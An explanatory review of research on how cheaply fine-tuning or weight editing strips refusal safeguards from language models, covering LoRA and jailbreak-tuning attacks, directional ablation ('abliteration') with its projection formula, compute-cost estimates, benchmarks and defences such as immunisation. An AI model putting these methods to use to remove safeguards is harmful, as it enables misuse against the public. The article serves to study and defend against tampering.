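# How cheaply fine-tuning or editing can remove a model's safeguards, and whether that cost measures safety

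## What does it mean for an unsafe model to be close to a safe one?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It works out each piece from the user's text and its weights, which are billions of numbers that shape its behaviour. Developers train most widely used models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who can change the weights can change this behaviour too. A small change is often enough to remove it. Researchers want to know how small that change can be, and whether its minimum size measures how safe the original model was.

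Most of the literature discusses this subject as tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. A developer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to a harmless task, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts that as tampering too.

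### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Each adjustment, called a step, changes the weights from w to w − η∇L(w), where L measures the prediction error, ∇L points in the direction in which L grows fastest, and the learning rate η scales the change. Pretraining takes a great many steps. Even the modest research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), with 6.9 billion weights each, were trained on 550 billion tokens, and leading models are trained on trillions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their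 core knowledge during pretraining.

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. A second, much shorter round of training, on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, turns it into an assistant and teaches it when to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use. This training does not necessarily remove the knowledge and skills the model would need to comply with a harmful request.

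Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a comparatively small set of examples, and the developer or anyone else with access can do it. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, about 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less. A model's weights are arranged in large matrices. The method freezes each chosen matrix W and trains only a small addition to it, BA, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is very small. *LoRA* describes cases where an r of one or two is enough.

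*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W with an r of 8. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Adding BA to W at the end gives an ordinary model of the same size and speed. On GPT-3, with r at 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the file that stores the result of fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA has made fine-tuning cheap for everyone, including people who want to remove refusals.

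### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, but a company that runs the model on its own machines adds other safeguards around it: input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, identity checks, and bans on accounts that break the rules. These work whatever the weights are, but only if whoever controls the machine keeps them running. Casper and colleagues note that a user who runs a downloaded copy can trivially disable them. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank one, and Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-Destructing Models* that users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code.

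Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so the safeguards inside the weights are the only ones a user cannot simply leave out. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle case because the customer supplies the training examples, but the provider does the training, keeps the weights, and leaves its filters and account bans in place.

### The reachable set and the attack cost

Developers test a model before release, and the test covers that one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) draws the awkward consequence: a model that passes can have descendants that would have failed, and no mechanism exists for testing the descendants before people use them. One response is to treat the descendants as part of what needs assessing. Write θ for the weights of the released model and B for a budget, which can count money, computing time, training examples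 or steps. (This B has nothing to do with the matrix in LoRA.) The reachable set is

R(θ, B) = { θ′ : some allowed change turns θ into θ′ at a cost of at most B }.

With a budget of zero, the set contains only the original model, and a larger budget can only add models. The analyst chooses which changes to allow, for example fine-tuning alone or direct edits to the weights as well.

An unsafe model is close to a safe one, in the sense that matters here, when it turns up in the reachable set at a small B. The attack cost puts a number on this. It is

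the least B for which some θ′ in R(θ, B) has h(θ′) ≥ φ and u(θ′) ≥ ρ · u(θ),

where h is a harm score, φ the threshold at which the analyst calls a model harmful, u the model's utility (its performance on ordinary, harmless tasks) and ρ the share of that utility the altered model has to keep. The utility condition rules out wrecks. A model with badly damaged weights may stop refusing and still be no use to anyone. Hossain and colleagues allow a loss of at most 10 per cent, which puts ρ at 0.9, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, likewise count the steps that harmful fine-tuning needs without degrading the model's original performance.

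Nobody can compute an attack cost exactly for a real model. Reachability comes from the study of dynamical systems, and *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) notes that the field's numerical methods work only in spaces of few dimensions. A language model has billions. In practice, researchers attack the model and record the cost of a successful attack. That cost is an upper limit, since an untried attack may have a lower cost. A failed attack sets no limit and gives only some reassurance, in proportion to how hard the attackers looked. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, every attack cost is finite, and a defender can at best make it large.

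*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018), which studies how networks trained for one task adapt to another, gives good reasons not to measure closeness by how far the weights have to move. Two networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function, and so behave identically. Fine-tuning can also fail to get from one task to another even when the two are close by an information-theoretic measure. In the paper's analysis, the chance of reaching a given solution within a given time splits into two factors, one that depends only on the two end points and one that depends on whether any likely path of small steps connects them. If there is no such path, a favourable end point does not help. Closeness also depends on direction, since going from a complex task to a simple one is typically easier than going back.

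Two models with different weights can answer every prompt identically, yet removing the safeguards from one can take less fine-tuning or editing than removing them from the other. Safety tests that only prompt the models can't detect this difference.

### Scoring harm and utility

Four measures recur in the experiments. The oldest is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. This rate depends on what counts as complying, and many studies have counted any answer without an explicit refusal. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reran an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43 per cent against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

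Their own measure, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1. An AI grader decides whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT grader gives 0 to a refusal and to an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the grader was off by 0.01 on average, while a search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48, nearly half the scale.

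The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with four-option multiple-choice questions, so blind guessing scores about 25 per cent. (Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public set.) A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The usual test of utility is MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a general exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question.

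Suppose a model starts at 0.05 on StrongREJECT and 60 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and the analyst sets φ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.9. After 40 steps of harmful fine-tuning the model scores 0.5 and 59 per cent, after 80 steps 0.8 and 57 per cent, and after 500 steps 0.9 and 41 per cent. At 80 steps it meets both conditions, since its StrongREJECT score is above 0.7 and its MMLU-Pro score is above 54 per cent, nine tenths of where it started. At 500 steps it is more compliant but doesn't count, because its MMLU-Pro score has fallen below 54 per cent. The attack cost is therefore at most 80 steps, and perhaps much less with a better choice of examples or learning rate.

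### What the change has to accomplish

The effort an attack takes varies enormously with what the attacker needs to change. In the easiest case, the model already contains the knowledge but refuses to provide it, so the attacker only has to restore compliance. Che and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples overcame GPT-3.5's refusals.

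Some developers have gone further and tried to remove the knowledge itself, through training called unlearning. Che and colleagues attacked a range of unlearning methods and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art ones, even though one might expect restoring suppressed knowledge to take far more training than undoing a habit.

In the third case, the model never had the ability, so the attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. They write that safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. These figures come from different models and use different units, examples in one case and steps in another, so they support only a rough ordering. The large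 gap is between reviving something the model once learned and teaching it something new. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the amount used in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with more resources could do.

### Where the idea came from

Henderson and colleagues wrote after the weights of Llama, a model that Meta had meant only for approved users, leaked onto the internet. They argued that developers should plan for the weights of powerful models to become generally available, and should make the weights themselves as harmless as possible. Their proposal, task blocking, was to train a model so that adapting it to a harmful task costs an attacker more than starting from scratch. They wrote F for the set of adaptation methods the attacker can search through, with the size of F standing loosely for the attacker's budget, and C(F, θ, p) for the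 computing cost of reaching performance p on the harmful task from weights θ. What a released model is worth to the attacker is then the saving

C(F, random weights, p) − C(F, θ, p),

which the defender wants to push down to zero for harmful tasks and keep large for useful ones. C is very nearly the attack cost defined above, without the condition on utility.

The experiment behind the proposal used a miniature version of BERT, an early language model. The harmful task was guessing a person's gender from a short biography, and the useful one was guessing their profession. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to make it less effective. Afterwards, an attacker with 50 attempts at finding good settings did about as well as if they had started from random weights. This was a much simpler test than one involving weapons knowledge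 in a large model, and it measured only how much data an attacker would need, leaving the amount of computing for later work.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, applied the idea to language models that refuse. Their attacker can run only a limited number of training steps, too few to build a model from scratch, and the defender sets the threshold φ. An immunised model must resist either strongly, meaning that no number of steps gets it past φ, or weakly, meaning that getting there takes more steps than the attacker can run. It must also stay about as capable as before and resist harmful examples the defender never saw. An optional further condition is that harmless fine-tuning should still work, because otherwise well-meaning users would have a reason to break the defence.

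*Representation Noising* (2024) restates the first condition as maximising the attack cost, defined as the minimum number of steps a successful attack needs. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) still uses this vocabulary, scoring its defence on resistance, utility and trainability. It finds that the defence slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, so it provides only weak resistance.

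The 2024 paper also explains why this matters, in what it calls the Vulnerability Argument: however safe a model is in use, "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe." Because removal must be easy and not just possible, the argument applies to refusals that an attacker can remove in an afternoon on one graphics card, but not to refusals that would take a year on a supercomputer. The argument also holds only if the underlying model can do serious harm once it stops refusing, which may be false for a small model with little dangerous knowledge.

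## How much fine-tuning does it take to remove refusals?

Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with as few as ten training examples, and in as little as a minute on one graphics processing unit (GPU). The first measurements date from October 2023. Researchers have since tested newer and larger models and searched more carefully for the best attack.

### The early studies

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's hosted service. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent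 for Llama and from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 examples, Llama reached 80 per cent. Training on ten examples took five steps on Llama and cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 examples each, which took about one GPU-hour. Before the attack, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0 and 25.5 per cent of 200 harmful questions, and afterwards to between 98 and 99.5 per cent. The effect generalised beyond the training examples. The 200 questions came from three categories that those examples had left out, and the effect also carried over to Chinese and French, although all the examples were in English. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely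 changed. Llama-2-13B-Chat's, for instance, fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

Yang and colleagues didn't have the hardware to fine-tune the largest Llama 2 model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned it on a single GPU by using LoRA and storing the frozen weights at reduced precision. This cost less than $200, including producing the training examples. The original model refused 95 per cent of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused five, or 0.6 per cent. These figures count refusals but don't measure how useful the answers were, a weakness that Souly and colleagues later found in many studies of this kind. However, the altered model did slightly better than the original on two general tests, so the training evidently hadn't badly damaged it.

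In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 on one GPU, in one minute for the version with 8 billion weights (8B) and 30 minutes for the 70B version. Standard LoRA-type training took 5 and 45 minutes and cost less than $0.50 and $2.50, respectively. After the standard training, the 8B model tried to answer 96 per cent of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, up from 4 per cent. Most of its ability scores fell only slightly, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76 to 68 per cent. The result of the training fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes. Once someone shares that file, others can attach it to their own copy of Llama 3 without doing any training.

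Volkov estimates that removing refusals from a model of roughly this ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is weak because it scales up the time another group needed to teach a 7B model to follow instructions, which is a different task. Part of the fall also comes from smaller models rather than better attack methods, since Llama 3 8B scores about as well on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, as an earlier Llama with 65 billion weights.

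### A systematic search for the best attack

Each of these studies used its own attack, training examples and scoring method, so it is hard to compare models across them. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same attacks on many models. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, and these were vulnerable too.

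Every model faced nine attacks:

- harmless fine-tuning of all the weights, and harmless fine-tuning with LoRA, which stand in for accidents
- the same two kinds of training on harmful examples
- training on harmful examples in French
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples also contain a jailbreak (a wording meant to get round refusals), so that the model learns to give way to it
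- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt

The success of a fine-tuning attack depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and poorly chosen settings can make a fragile model look robust. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, using a search program to pick the settings, except for the attack on internal representations, which took too much compute to repeat. They discarded trials in which the model lost more than 10 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the general exam, and reported the highest remaining StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

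The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every one of the 21 models, and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One form of jailbreak-tuning had the highest average score, 0.84, and the top result on 14 of the 21 models. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker who knew nothing about jailbreaks would have scored almost as high.

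Each fine-tuning attack drew on 1,350 examples and ran for at most 1,024 steps. This was enough to make every undefended 7–8B model in the benchmark score at least 0.86 while keeping nine tenths of its utility. The benchmark doesn't show how many fewer examples or steps would have been enough. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, which suggests that the number of examples matters only moderately.

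Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have been through pretraining only, with the assistants made from them. If a developer's later training gave lasting protection, the assistants should have been harder to corrupt. The Qwen3 assistants were slightly harder to corrupt, with the 4B version averaging 0.76 across the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its base model. The Llama assistants scored higher than their base models, because after an attack they refused about as often but gave better answers when they complied.

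Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Two further tests used larger models, with 64 harmful examples, LoRA and 30 trials each. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models of the same families in the main experiment. With jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, almost the same as the 8B model in its family. Two models are too few to conclude that larger models are easier to corrupt, but these results show no sign that size protects them.

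### Why the attacked model must stay capable

Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful answers can produce a nearly useless model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, which had required the altered Qwen3-8B to score at least 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro, the highest-scoring attack with full fine-tuning cut the model's score from 59 to 18 per cent. Random guessing on questions with ten options would score 10 per cent. Such a model readily answers harmful requests, and an AI grader may find its answers specific and convincing, but they would probably be little help to someone attempting a difficult technical task.

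A similar confusion can make small models look safe. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 0.76, while the 8B model scored 0.84. The small model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Its refusals were no more durable, since the two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12 and 10 per cent.

MMLU-Pro is an imperfect stand-in for the abilities an attacker would care about. When an attack cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, it also cut scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding by at least a tenth in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Scores on a test of practical biology research skills showed no such connection, so whether an attacked model stayed within the MMLU-Pro limit does not show whether it became worse at biology.

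### The computing cost

A common rule of thumb puts the computing cost of training at

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

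Take an invented attack on an 8B model that uses 500 examples of 100 tokens each and goes through them five times. That makes 250,000 tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁵) = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in two minutes. LoRA would need somewhat less, because it doesn't compute adjustments for the frozen weights. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens costs

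C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is 60 million times as much and would keep that GPU busy for about 230 years. These figures fit the reported ones reasonably well. Volkov needed minutes for the attack, and puts the pretraining of the older 65B Llama at more than 100 GPU-years.

N appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the ratio of 60 million is the ratio of the two token counts. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to attack, but also ten times as much to pretrain on the same text. The attack on a 70B model would take the GPU in the example about 18 minutes. This assumes that a larger model needs no more examples, which agrees with the test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

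An attacker who doesn't know good settings also spends compute on failed attempts. Forty trials of the invented run would take 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, still only one part in 1.5 million of the compute used for pretraining. Compute is therefore unlikely to be the main expense. FLOP counts leave out the work of writing or generating examples and the knowledge needed to run the training. Even so, Lermen and colleagues paid for both their examples and their GPU out of the same $200.

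### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues trained their two models for one pass on each of several widely used collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share of harmful instructions whose answers got the worst grade rose from below 1 per cent to between 12 and 19 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from about 5 per cent to 24 per cent with one collection and 32 per cent with another. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

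Mixing examples of refusals into the training data only partly helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo had started at 5.5 per cent and rose to 32 per cent when fine-tuned without these examples. Adding 250 of them lowered the figure to 22 per cent, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning still made models more harmful while barely reducing their abilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after the two harmless attacks, compared with 0.85 after the malicious ones. But *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no erosion in three fairly recent models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen, after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless examples. An AI judge scored their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. After fine-tuning, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13, and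 the one with a reported starting score had begun at 1.01.

Differences between the two studies could explain this. Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful outcome in 40 trials, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed set-up, which is closer to what a developer with no bad intentions would do. The harmless texts also differed, with one study using passages from books and the other using requests with answers. It seems that ordinary fine-tuning of a recent model often does little damage, but that a developer can't count on this without retesting the model.

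Harmless data can weaken safeguards much more when it trains the model out of refusing. Wang and colleagues reworded harmless requests so that the model tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original, harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the 520 harmful prompts rose to 2.82, compared with 1.13 after ordinary harmless training and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples. They argue that the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and that this habit spreads to harmful requests.

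They found two conditions for the spread. First, the training has to overcome a strong tendency to refuse. In one experiment they made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers, which the model initially refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 per cent of the time. After training, the harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. Second, the reworded requests must not share a superficial pattern, because otherwise the model can learn to ignore that pattern and keep its other refusals. They tested this with two sets of examples that the model initially refused more than 90 per cent of the time. After training, the model answered 5 per cent of harmful prompts without a refusal when the set had such a pattern, and 69 per cent when it didn't. Each experimental setup had only one training run, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

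Training a model to reason, by writing out intermediate steps before answering, may also weaken its safeguards. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared two branches of OLMo 3, an open family of models, that started from the same base model. The finished reasoning branch gave unsafe answers to 7.6 per cent of harmful prompts on one test and 15.3 per cent on another, while the ordinary assistant branch gave them to 3.9 and 9.8 per cent. The assistant branch was safest after its first round of training, at 3.0 and 4.8 per cent, and became less safe in later rounds.

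The branches differed in their training data and objectives, so this comparison can't establish that reasoning training caused the difference. Some of the effect may not come from changed weights. Latif and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3 model, in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase at the largest size was small enough to be due to chance.

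Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was trained on ten harmful examples, and found that the internal activity associated with refusal weakened and shifted to different directions. It concludes that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss, which fits the finding that attacked models keep most of their other abilities. For harmless fine-tuning, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If the rest of the model still recognises such requests, this would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

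*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists five other explanations from earlier research for why fine-tuning can remove refusals: safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer; it depends on a small share of the weights; a model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much longer pretraining; new examples can override safety training when they are similar to the examples used for it; and particular features of the new examples' content can also override it.

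## Can safeguards be removed by editing weights, without training?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards without training, by working out an edit from the model's activations and applying it with ordinary arithmetic. The best-known edit is directional ablation, which stops a model writing along one chosen direction in its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to disable refusals in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They estimated the computing cost for a 70B model at less than $5. Practitioners call edits of this kind abliteration.

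### How directional ablation works

For each token, a model keeps a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in that space correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other, which largely cancels out whatever the two groups have in common. They then scaled the difference to length one to get the direction r.

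Removing every activation's component along r made the models answer harmful requests. Adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents. It may be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal.

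The same removal can be built into the weights. Each layer uses a matrix W to produce its output, and the edit replaces it with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W,

where I leaves a vector as it is and rrᵀ picks out the part along r. (This r is a direction, not the rank in LoRA.) With the edit in every matrix that writes to the activations, no layer can write along r.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a layer whose output is (3, 1). The component of the output along r is

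0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6,

so the edit subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). That has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. An output already at right angles to r, such as (4, −3), comes through unchanged. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the edit takes away one and leaves 4,095, which helps to explain why other abilities mostly survive.

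The directional ablation edit also has the form of a rank-one LoRA update, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. Directional ablation calculates these matrices using harmful requests but no answers to them, whereas a LoRA attack learns the matrices by training on harmful answers.

### What the edit costs in ability

Arditi and colleagues found little damage. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama-3 70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5 on that test. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse, so a model without refusals might well answer them differently.

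Some of that loss seems to come from a poor estimate of the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a direction that could be ablated to remove refusals while changing harmless answers as little as possible. Ablating the direction they found cut the loss on TruthfulQA by 40 per cent on average.

The edit's success varied with the model and the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 per cent. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 23 per cent when given its default system prompt and 80 per cent without it. Someone running their own copy can leave the system prompt out.

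### Is it getting harder on newer models?

The developer of a newer editing method reported in 2026 that directional ablation increasingly fails on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this in November on four pairs of models with 22 to 32 billion weights and one pair of small Qwen models. Each of the four larger pairs consisted of an older and a newer release from the same family.

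Young applied three direction-based edits to every model: plain directional ablation, a variant designed to do less damage, and one that removes four directions. A fourth edit, without using a direction, adds a rank-50 matrix to each chosen matrix, fitted so that the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. It requires some optimisation of each matrix, but no training of the model as a whole. Young ran 100 trials to find good settings for each edit, limiting how far it could shift the first token of harmless answers. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 other harmful requests. The table gives the percentage refused in the four larger pairs.

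| Model | Unedited | Average of three direction-based edits | Optimised edit | Lowest of the four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 61.4 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 66.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
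| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Safeguards have become harder to remove from some newer models and easier to remove from others, depending on the method. The newer OLMo kept far more of its refusals than the older one after direction-based edits, but not after the optimised edit. The newer Qwen was harder to change with most methods, though it also refused 13 points more before any editing. The newer Gemma was much easier to change with the optimised edit. It refused slightly more than the older Gemma after direction-based edits, but that increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and refusals fell slightly on the other 772 requests.

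Most of these differences could be noise. When Young repeated the searches on the small pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Young modelled this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase stood out from it under both.

The last column matters most because an attacker would use whichever edit works best. Even those figures are too high for some models. Edited versions that other people had already published refused 1.4 per cent of the requests for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7 per cent for Olmo-3.1-32B, with average ability within one point of the original. The failure of one attack also doesn't show that others will fail. Plain directional ablation left Gemma 4 refusing 90 per cent of requests, as many as before, but the optimised edit reduced this to below 1 per cent.

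Young's edits changed the average score on five ability tests by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, although a few individual scores fell much further. On the larger models, a full search took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimised edit. A second judge rated three quarters of the non-refusals as harmful. Young ran all the models with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

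### One direction or several?

If removing one direction disables refusal, it's tempting to conclude that refusal has only one. Wollschläger and colleagues found many more in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their search turned up whole cones of directions, each cone made of all the mixtures

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

of n directions at right angles, with no λ below zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though more of the directions worked poorly as n grew, especially in small models.

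Directions at right angles can still depend on one another, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that removing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and several directions met this stricter test. Removing more of these directions at once from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single direction found by averaging. This suggests that the directions act through partly separate mechanisms, although the search used the same target answers for every direction.

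Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. In a 3B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. Different estimation methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions were not enough for refusals unrelated to safety, such as when the instructions told the model to refuse everything.

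Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, reach an intermediate conclusion. They estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, but adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased their refusals. The choice mattered more when removing a direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction estimated from one kind of refusal eliminated at most 14 per cent of refusals, while removing a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81 per cent.

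These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because refusal can involve many directions even when removing one well-chosen direction is enough to disable it. Five directions each add some protection if an attacker must remove all of them to stop the refusals, but if removing any one is enough, they only give the attacker more options. For harmful requests, most of the evidence suggests that the directions provide little backup for one another, although the combined removals in Gemma 2 2B suggest that they provide some.

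A defender who thinks refusal depends mostly on one direction can train the model to refuse without it, or disguise it. Young cites two experiments on Llama-3-8B. In one, training against the direction's removal cut the attack's success rate from 53 to 10 per cent. In the other, decoy directions cut it from 88.7 to 18 per cent. These defences may offer little protection against edits that never estimate a direction, and Young recommends testing them against such edits.

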